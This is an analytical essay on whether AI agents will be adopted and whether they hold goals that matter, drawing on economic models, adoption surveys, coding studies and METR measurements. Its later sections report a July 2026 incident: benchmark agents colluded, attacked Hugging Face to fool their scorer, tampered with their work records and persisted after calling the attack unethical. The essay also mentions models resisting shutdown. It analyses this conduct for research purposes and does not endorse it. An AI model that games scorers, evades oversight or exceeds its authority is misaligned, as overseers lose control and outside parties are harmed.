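Slow adoption helps because people can learn from small failures before large ones happen. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. To learn from agents' failures in the same way, people need the early ones to be visible and small enough to recover from. Bengio raised this problem in the 2019 debate, saying that the damage was limited and local when only weak people and organizations had the wrong aims. As the systems become more powerful, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

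Slow average adoption is also weak evidence about the fastest adopters. If 1% of 1,000 large companies give powerful agents broad authority, this will look rare in a survey, but ten companies will have done it. AI developers don't have to wait for customers, because they can use their own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise mainly from using AI rather than from developing it, but that distinction doesn't help much when the developer is also the user.

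*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the labor market may change slowly but denies that this is the important question. The AI Futures Project goes further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Adoption figures can settle only the second objection. The best evidence that people will have time to correct mistakes would be a series of modest accidents caused by agents, with companies fixing each problem before a worse accident happened. A severe accident involving an agent that very few organizations had adopted would be strong evidence against that claim, even if adoption elsewhere was as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

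In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still expect AI to affect jobs slowly, but now accept that attackers can do damage without waiting for organizations to adopt it. Though they are discussing people who misuse AI, the same would be true of an agent that escaped its developer's control.

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they became a standard part of defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would also help against a hostile agent, so resilience could lower P(C|A) even if adoption is fast. But Kapoor and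 Narayanan don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they call the government's record on resilience so far underwhelming.

### Barak's forklift

Barak is the least skeptical of the group about agents. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but adds to its driver's strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kilograms for 24 meters in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. He thinks a language model can add intelligence to an agent in the same way, whether that agent is a person or another AI.

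He bases this on how developers use their computing power. In models like GPT-3.5, he says, 99.9% of it went into learning to predict the next word, and the training that turned the predictor into a chatbot was a small addition. He doubts that a system could learn as much by acting and waiting for a reward. In his example, a model needs 3.6 trillion training steps. If each step required a one-second action, a single system would need about 114,000 years. Simulations and many copies working at once would shorten this greatly, but learning to predict existing text would still take far fewer resources.

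When readers brought up Branwen's essay, Barak replied that he was not arguing against it. He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them out of predictors, and that tools alone may not bring the same economic benefits. He disputes a common forecast that one agent will become far more intelligent than everything else and take over. If nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that other agents can also use, he expects many agents with competing objectives. He says this outcome "might not be safer, but it is different".

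One commenter thought that most worried researchers already accepted the distinction between intelligence and agency, and that Barak concluded too much from it. A predictor is easy to turn into an agent, and competition pushes people to do it. The 99.9% is the predictor's share of computing power, which may not match its share of the danger, just as a forklift driver weighs much less than the forklift but decides where it goes. Developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning since 2023, so the predictor's share may be lower now.

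Barak would look right if prediction continued to supply most of the best systems' ability and rival agents stayed roughly equal. He would look wrong if reinforcement learning came to supply most of that ability, or if one developer kept its best predictor to itself and its agents pulled far ahead of everyone else's.

A skeptic might add, though Barak's post does not claim this, that people could use the shared predictors to keep agents in check. Bengio and Drexler both have plans of this kind, which would be easier to carry out if attackers and defenders were roughly equal. But more agents also means more chances for one to go wrong. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of becoming dangerous, and their failures are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will. The other nine might then stop it, with help from the people who run them. If all ten use the same predictor,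 though, they may share the flaw that made the first one dangerous.

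## How much agents are worth, and how widely firms use them

Most of the skeptics accept that companies will use agents because agents are worth money. It is harder to say how much more agents are worth than tools, and people argued about this for years with hardly any numbers. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, an unfinished page that Katja Grace last edited in 2024, offers only the judgment that systems with preferences "appear likely to often be commercially desirable".

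Better evidence now exists. It consists of one economic model, some surveys of businesses, and detailed records of what programmers produce.

### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do a person's job at least as well as the person and can make copies of themselves. Both economies start identical, and Sytsma presents them as extremes rather than predictions.

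He uses a standard formula for output, with one change for agents:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent is worth ω people, and Sytsma sets ω between 1 and 10. If K and A stay the same, doubling the workforce raises output by about 57%. The workforce would take over a century to double in Tool World, where the population grows by 0.5% to 0.7% a year. In Agent World, a company can add workers by buying computers.

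The number of agents is the stock of AI hardware multiplied by the number of agents each unit can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware, and the price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit also runs more agents as hardware gets cheaper. This effect is meant to represent agents helping to make more agents, and by 2035 it multiplies the number of agents per unit by between 1.2 and 5.1.

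Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, a researcher with AI assistance does the work of 1.1 to 1.9 unassisted researchers. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people, and there can be billions of AI researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations from his ranges. He got these results:

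| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median run. Its mean output in 2045 was about 3.6 times Tool World's.

### How a few runs raise the average

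Sytsma writes that the 3.8-point difference compounds to produce the larger economy, but it doesn't compound to a factor of 3.6. After 20 years, an economy growing 5.8% a year is about 2.1 times as large as one growing 2.0% a year. With the median gap of 2.6 points, it is only about 1.7 times as large.

The figure of 3.6 is an average of output taken after each run has compounded, so the fastest runs have a large effect on it. In an invented example of ten runs, Agent World grows 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the comparison world in nine runs and 14.6 points faster in the tenth. The median gap is then 2.6 and the mean is 3.8, as in Sytsma's results. After 20 years, Agent World is about 1.7 times as large as the comparison world in each of the nine runs and about 15 times as large in the tenth. The average ratio is 3.0, and the tenth run accounts for half of it.

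In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run in which it was 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average ratio across 1,000 runs. The 1.7 therefore describes a typical run better than the 3.6, although a government worried about falling behind a rival might care a lot about the extreme runs.

The typical run still depends on Sytsma's choice of ranges, and someone with different guesses could get a very different median from the same equations. The input that best predicted the gap was the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run. His highest value for it is 1,000 times his lowest, and he says there is no direct evidence for either. He labels three other inputs "pure speculation": when agents can start to copy themselves, how strongly cheap hardware speeds this up, and whether AI researchers will make new ideas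 easier or harder to find.

In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew faster than Agent World, by about 0.1 points a year on average. Sytsma's explanation is that agents in these runs were scarce and not much better than people. Another reason is probably that his equation for research in Agent World counts people and agents but leaves out the help that researchers get from tools. A real economy with agents could keep its tools, so these runs are poor evidence that agents sometimes slow growth.

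### The tools in Tool World are weak

Sytsma admits that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of the human population. But his equation for Tool World also limits the tools themselves, because AI can affect output only by helping people find new ideas. If an accountant with an AI tool completes twice as many tax returns a day, output in the model doesn't rise. This largely explains why tools add only 0.2 points a year to growth.

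The limit on researchers matters even more. If Bengio's Scientist AI made scientists ten times as productive without having any goals, technology would at first grow by 9% a year under Sytsma's equation, instead of the 0.9% at the start of his model. Tool World excludes this possibility because its tools never make a researcher more than 1.9 times as productive.

Drexler's AI services don't fit in Tool World either. They would do whole jobs, such as running a laboratory's robots for six weeks, without open-ended goals. Sytsma counts AI that replaces a worker as an agent, so he would credit much of the services' output to Agent World.

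The 3.8-point gap therefore measures how much more AI that can replace people is worth than narrow AI that can't. It doesn't measure how much a general agent adds to very capable tools and services, which is probably much less. Sytsma's model supports the forecast that people will want AI to do whole jobs, but it doesn't refute Drexler's claim that they can get this without general agents.

Agent World also contains no catastrophes, because Sytsma assumes that somebody has solved the problem of keeping agents safe. In the formula for total risk, he sets P(C|A) to zero. He calculates that, to make up for Tool World's lower output up to 2045, its safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on how much the society dislikes risk.

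He calls this threshold relatively modest. For example, with the same invented probabilities of catastrophe as before (0.10 with agents and 0.001 without them), a society should choose Tool World even at the highest of Sytsma's prices if it would give up more than about 28 years of output to avoid the catastrophe. If the growth gap continues after 2045, he puts the price at up to 7.7 times current output, and the 28 years rise to about 78. Most people would presumably give up more than that to avoid permanently losing control of their future.

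By the model's median estimate, having agents that can copy themselves one year sooner would also be worth about 60% of a year's output. For the United States, that is about $1.4 trillion for each month saved. The estimates range widely, from 20% to 380%, and assume that hurrying doesn't make the agents less safe.

### Why a company's incentive is different

No company can choose between these two economies, and the gap between them is a poor guide to what an agent would earn for the company that bought it. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull ahead. At Sytsma's discount rate of 8%, a dollar of profit 15 years from now is worth about 32 cents today.

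Much of the gain also goes to people outside the company that uses the agents, since it can't keep all the benefit of the ideas they discover. Growth is fastest when agents make up at least 90% of all researchers, a share that one company can't bring about alone. When agents make up less than a quarter, they add little.

A company can also have a strong incentive to use agents that add little to its profits in the long run. For example, a haulage company might have revenue of $100 million and costs of $95 million. If agents cut its costs by $4 million, its profit rises from $5 million to $9 million. Its competitors then buy the same agents and cut their prices, and the company's revenue falls to $96 million. Its profit is back to $5 million, but without agents it would be $1 million.

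Agents were worth $4 million a year to this company both before and after its competitors bought them, but its profit ended up unchanged because its customers got the benefit as lower prices. Branwen's argument about competition works this way in an ordinary business, so company profits are an unreliable measure of the pressure to adopt agents.

In other industries the incentive can exceed the benefit to society. A trading firm whose agent beats its rivals by a millisecond mostly takes money they would have made. Sytsma's model leaves out this kind of gain, as well as rivalry between countries.

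### Large companies are adopting agents, but profits look flat

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about how their organizations use AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion said their organizations were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots. That share was 27% a year earlier. Among respondents at smaller organizations, it stayed at 22%.

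An organization counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one part of its business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the figures by department, which range from 12% of respondents for IT down to 3% for manufacturing. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the whole enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents.

The survey defines an agent as an AI system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by itself. Software that handles a refund would qualify, so these are agents in the weak sense. The survey supports the forecast that large companies will buy agents, which few skeptics deny, but it contains almost no information about how much authority the companies give them.

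Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit. IT Brief Australia reported 39% for the previous year's survey. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this as a sign that organizations take a long time to benefit much from a new technology. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had, which also fits that view.

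However, the flat profit figure is weak evidence that agents aren't worth buying. The question covered all AI, and agents could have changed the result only slightly. About 36% of respondents work at large organizations, where the share scaling agents rose by 13 points. That increase is less than 5% of the whole sample. Even if all of the newcomers had made their first profit from AI through agents, the total would have risen only from 37% to about 42%. A company that doubled its profit from AI would not have changed the figure, since it was already in the 37%. And the haulage company would truthfully answer that agents had not raised its profit.

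Companies' spending decisions may be more informative. Nearly a third of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Those decisions saved the price of the software, and someone had to trust the agents enough to forgo buying it.

The survey is also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies with well-controlled agents will do better. Tinkoff and colleagues use "high performers" for the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organizations' operating profit and say it has brought significant value. In most departments, their organizations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check AI's output and to be working to prevent AI from taking unauthorized actions.

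This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it also fits the forecast that the most successful companies will use the most agents. But there were only 92 high performers, and they judged their own success. A well-run company might be good at both making money and managing risk, even if neither causes the other. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so evidence from a source with less at stake would help.

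### The official count

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20% and 23% expected to within six months.

These figures are much lower than McKinsey's partly because most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to August 2026, shows about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI and more than a third of the largest.

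Workers report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure for firms, about 18%, with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Employees at large firms account for some of the difference. Some people probably also use a chatbot at work even though their employer doesn't consider the business an AI user.

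In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements might have said no to the old question and yes to the new one, so some of the jump at that point came from the change in wording rather than from growth. On the old question, Allen found that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

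Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' forecasts with what they reported six months later, according to TechInformed. In late 2025 more than a fifth of businesses thought they would soon be using AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 21% were. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%.

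This series gives some support to the forecast of slow adoption, since nearly four years after ChatGPT's release most American businesses still said they didn't use AI. But adoption is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suggests. If the share kept rising by three points every six months, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer, fairly, that using a technology differs from reorganizing a business around it. The larger problem is that the Census question covers every kind of AI. A shop that asks a chatbot for recipes and a bank that lets agents move money each count as one firm using AI, so the series can't show whether agents are replacing tools.

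### What agents add for programmers

Software is the best place to compare agents with tools, because programmers have used both and keep detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types and is clearly a tool, from agents that work while a developer watches and from agents that complete a task alone.

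Developers tend to try new software when they are busy, which would make any new product look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. To check the method, they applied it to GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect.

A "commit" is a saved set of changes, a "pull request" is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a "release" is a version published for people to use. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, the developers' output had changed by these amounts:

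| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | not reported |

Supervised agents increased every kind of output by more than autocomplete did, which supports the forecast that buyers will prefer agents to tools. But the gains shrank at each stage toward a finished product. Together, the three kinds of AI raised commits by about 180% but releases by only about 30%.

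The 30% includes no effect from autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues don't report one because these agents can't publish releases themselves. So the table can't show whether agents produce more finished software working alone than under supervision. The effect for supervised agents, 20% overall, varies by product. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but the estimates for the two other products listed separately are close to zero.

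Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. They found more new apps, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study covers public projects, so it could miss gains in software that companies write for themselves.

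### The bottleneck is the people

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do between stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is low enough that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

Suppose 1% more code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, and the reviewers' effort stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. At this elasticity, unlimited code multiplies output by (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the initial percentage increase in output from 1% more code (0.5 in this example).

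Sytsma assumes the opposite for Agent World, that agents can replace people perfectly. He acknowledges that Agent World would grow much more slowly than he estimates if agents and people need each other as much as programmers and their software seem to. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since 0.25 concerns stages of writing software and Sytsma's assumption concerns all the work in an economy. Still, 0.25 comes from data, whereas he assumed perfect replacement partly to get an upper bound.

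Skeptics can cite this as evidence that agents will change the economy slowly, but it also supports Branwen's argument. A company that already has coding agents gains almost nothing from writing code even faster, so it would gain most by speeding up the people involved or removing them from the process. The 26% limit no longer applies if AI can also do the reviewing.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control group to account for other changes at the company.

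The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started to use AI, then grew with practice, doubling after roughly nine months of use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests also got larger, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were concentrated in newer projects, with hardly any in old code.

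He and colleagues regard these large gains as an upper bound. The company was enthusiastic about AI and let developers use as much of it as they wanted. It also announced that it would judge success by the number of pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to produce more of them. Nobody measured whether customers got better software or the company made more money.

Each reviewer's load doubled. Within months, automated systems were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Branwen, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect this kind of rubber-stamping when a person has to approve everything. The company set a target for output and its reviewers couldn't keep up, but it doesn't seem to have decided that human review was unnecessary.

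The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. They expect companies to replace constant approval with other controls, and automated review is one. But a flat rate of ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about rare and serious ones, which a tired reviewer is also more likely to miss.

Something similar may be happening in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. Of these, 61% have no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

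### What the sellers gain

AI laboratories decide whether to build agents, and their incentive differs from their customers'. It is hard to measure that incentive by revenue because companies often sell agents and tools together. A GitHub Copilot subscription, for example, covers autocomplete, supervised agents and an autonomous agent, so its revenue doesn't show which feature customers wanted.

Agents are attractive to sellers partly because they use a lot of computing. Laboratories charge many business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. At $5 per million tokens, a chatbot answer that takes 1,000 tokens would bring in half a cent, while an agent that uses a million tokens to repair a program would bring in $5. The seller would receive the $5 even if the repair were worth little to the customer.

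In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said their organizations had limited their use of AI because of running costs. Michael Chui, a co-author of the survey, explains that the price of a token has fallen but the number of tokens used has grown faster. High performers, the organizations that say they gain the most from AI, had run into cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others. These organizations would apparently use more agents if agents were cheaper, which supports the forecast that use will keep growing. It also means that adoption could slow if prices stop falling.

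A few companies may be making most of the sales of coding agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. The count mixes different units and leaves out private work, so the true share could be quite different. If the 77% figure is roughly right, Barak's picture of many roughly equal agents doesn't describe the current market in terms of who does the work. It could still be accurate about ability, since an agent can do most of the work without being much more capable than the others.

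## Whether the agents now in use have goals that matter

The forecast that agents would be built has come true in its weak form, since people now buy software that plans several steps and carries them out. But the argument about loss of control depends on an agent that pursues something its users did not ask for and keeps pursuing it when they object. It is much less clear whether anyone has built one.

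### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of agents' progress. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, an increase of about eight doublings in three years.

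METR gives several caveats about these figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work alone. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who knew the project might need far less time. Software can usually check whether an attempt at one of these tasks succeeded, but it can rarely check a whole job. METR also calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can't show how much further Mythos Preview got.

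The figures also depend on which tasks METR includes. It first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and later, using a larger set of tasks, at about 3 hours 34 minutes. In March 2026 it corrected a calculation mistake, lowering recent models' figures by up to 20%. Errors of this size hardly affect the overall trend, in which the horizon has grown more than 250-fold, but they matter when comparing two models released a month apart.

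In November METR published results from a harder set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This is roughly what one would expect, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. It is some comfort, since taking control from people is about as open-ended as a task gets, but software can easily check whether a model has broken into a computer.

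### Agents inside the laboratories

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

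The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates on real work. In October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Even 46% is much lower than METR's chart would suggest, because METR expects a model from early 2026 to succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks.

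The gap is also wide at higher reliability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing that Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. He calculates that agents doing real work reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Agents that fail this often are unlikely to carry out a long secret plan, although they can still do damage by trying.

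The agents are also working with less supervision. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A researcher who spent the whole working day watching them would have about ten minutes for each hour of their work.

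Anthropic let METR staff study its research for 11 weeks. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI had mostly assisted people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the speed-up.

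### Four questions to ask of an agent

All these figures measure ability, and a very able system might still have no aim that anyone needs to worry about. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud-computing bill without touching the backups. Four questions help to show whether the agent has goals that matter:

1. Does it pursue an outcome across many steps? It might switch off a server, check the bill and choose its next step from the result.
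2. Does it persist against obstacles? If a server won't shut down, it looks for another way.
3. Does it go beyond its instructions? It deletes the backups because they cost the most.
4. Does its aim outlast the task? The company gives it a different job, and it goes on deleting things to save money.

For a thermostat, the answer to the first question is yes, and on a cold night the answer to the second is arguably yes too. The fourth question matters most for loss of control, because an agent whose aim ends with the task has little reason to keep itself running afterwards.

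For today's best agents, the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault, so an agent can't finish it without acting on what has already happened. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

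Time horizons provide almost no evidence about the fourth question, since a person sets each task and the run stops when the task is over. METR's procedure contains a hint about the third question. Before METR publishes a result, its reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated and rescore them where necessary.

### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face provides much better evidence on the last two questions. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program by exploiting one specific weakness, and was told that any other approach would fail. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, the permitted approach could not work.

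OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined the incident during six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). With a great deal of help from AI, they read the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they went.

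They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Stealing answers was less important, because the agents had already worked out how to produce them. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting an answer in a forbidden way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. ("Believed" and "hoped" summarize what the agents wrote and did. The argument doesn't depend on whether they felt anything.)

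This answers the third question. The agents had explicit instructions, and they kept going even though they wrote that what they were doing was out of scope and unethical.

The fourth question, whether the aim outlasts the task, is harder to answer. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could teach other agents something. In many cases a coordinating agent assigned a long-running agent to recruit others that had little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that its own score was already lost, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. For these agents the aim did outlast the task, if "the task" means the one OpenAI gave them.

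But the aim was still to pass the benchmark, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign of a larger project behind it. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply by July 12, partly because many of the runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and partly because the break-in had produced little that helped with the scorer.

If OpenAI launched, say, 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that exchanged messages were 6% of them. That figure is too low as an estimate of how many agents would misbehave, because most never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, but agents in general would probably do so less often, since the ones that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

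Wijk and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their investigation. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not question the other model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the two questions one would most like answered, which are how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

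### Two more cases

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). The count doesn't show that agents misbehave as often in ordinary work, but if they did, someone running four agents would have about a 29% chance of at least one unsanctioned action. A count like this is relevant to the third question but not the fourth, because an agent can exceed its authority just to finish the job.

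In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 18. The decision suggests that such failures are not limited to one benchmark, but a model can exceed its scope without having any lasting goal in doing so.

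### Did training create a goal nobody asked for?

One reading of these incidents is that extensive reinforcement learning taught the systems to pursue a good score for its own sake and to treat their instructions as another obstacle. This would be an example of the implicit agency that Bengio and colleagues warn about, and it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from training on hard tasks.

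This reading explains why agents with impossible tasks didn't simply report that the tasks were impossible. About a fifth of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and where they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The reading explains this too, because a system that had learned to pursue scores would try to fool whatever awards them.

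Some support comes from outside the incident. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so the behavior did not begin with this benchmark. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished objectives.

The reading does not explain as well why some agents gave up their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the group. Training may have taught these agents to value passing scores for any agent, or they may have had nothing left to lose, as the recruiter said. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". They also mention that some may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

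### Or was it a bad test?

The other reading is that the agents, in a badly configured test, tried much too hard to finish their assigned tasks and had no aim beyond them. OpenAI gave them tasks that many could not complete honestly and budgets that let some run for days, and it accidentally gave them a way to talk to one another. Most of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that the investigators call highly persistent.

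This explains why the agents kept returning to the scorer, and why the attack faded when it stopped being useful for that purpose. It fits Drexler's view that dangerous behavior depends on how developers set up and train a system, and that bounded, task-focused work gives AI no general reason to seek power. The remedy would be better tests, with solvable tasks and real isolation.

Poor test design does not explain very well why so many agents went ahead after writing that the attack was wrong. A badly designed exam gives students a chance to cheat, but most of them would not break into another school to do it. The agents had learned something, in training or from human writing, that made them put a passing score above a rule they understood.

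This reading is also less reassuring than it may sound. Drexler himself wants bounded objectives to penalize side effects, and the July incident shows why. The agents attacked an outside company just to pass a benchmark, so an agent can do serious harm without any goal that outlasts its task. The loss of control that worries Bengio also requires that people be unable to stop the agents, and agents whose goals end with the run are much easier to stop.

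### What would tell the readings apart

The incident can't settle which reading is right, because both predict it. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that cheating on this scale had a probability of 0.5 if training had created a lasting goal and 0.4 if the agents were task-bound. The evidence would then favor a lasting goal by only 1.25 to 1, and someone who began undecided should raise their confidence in a lasting goal from 50% to about 56%.

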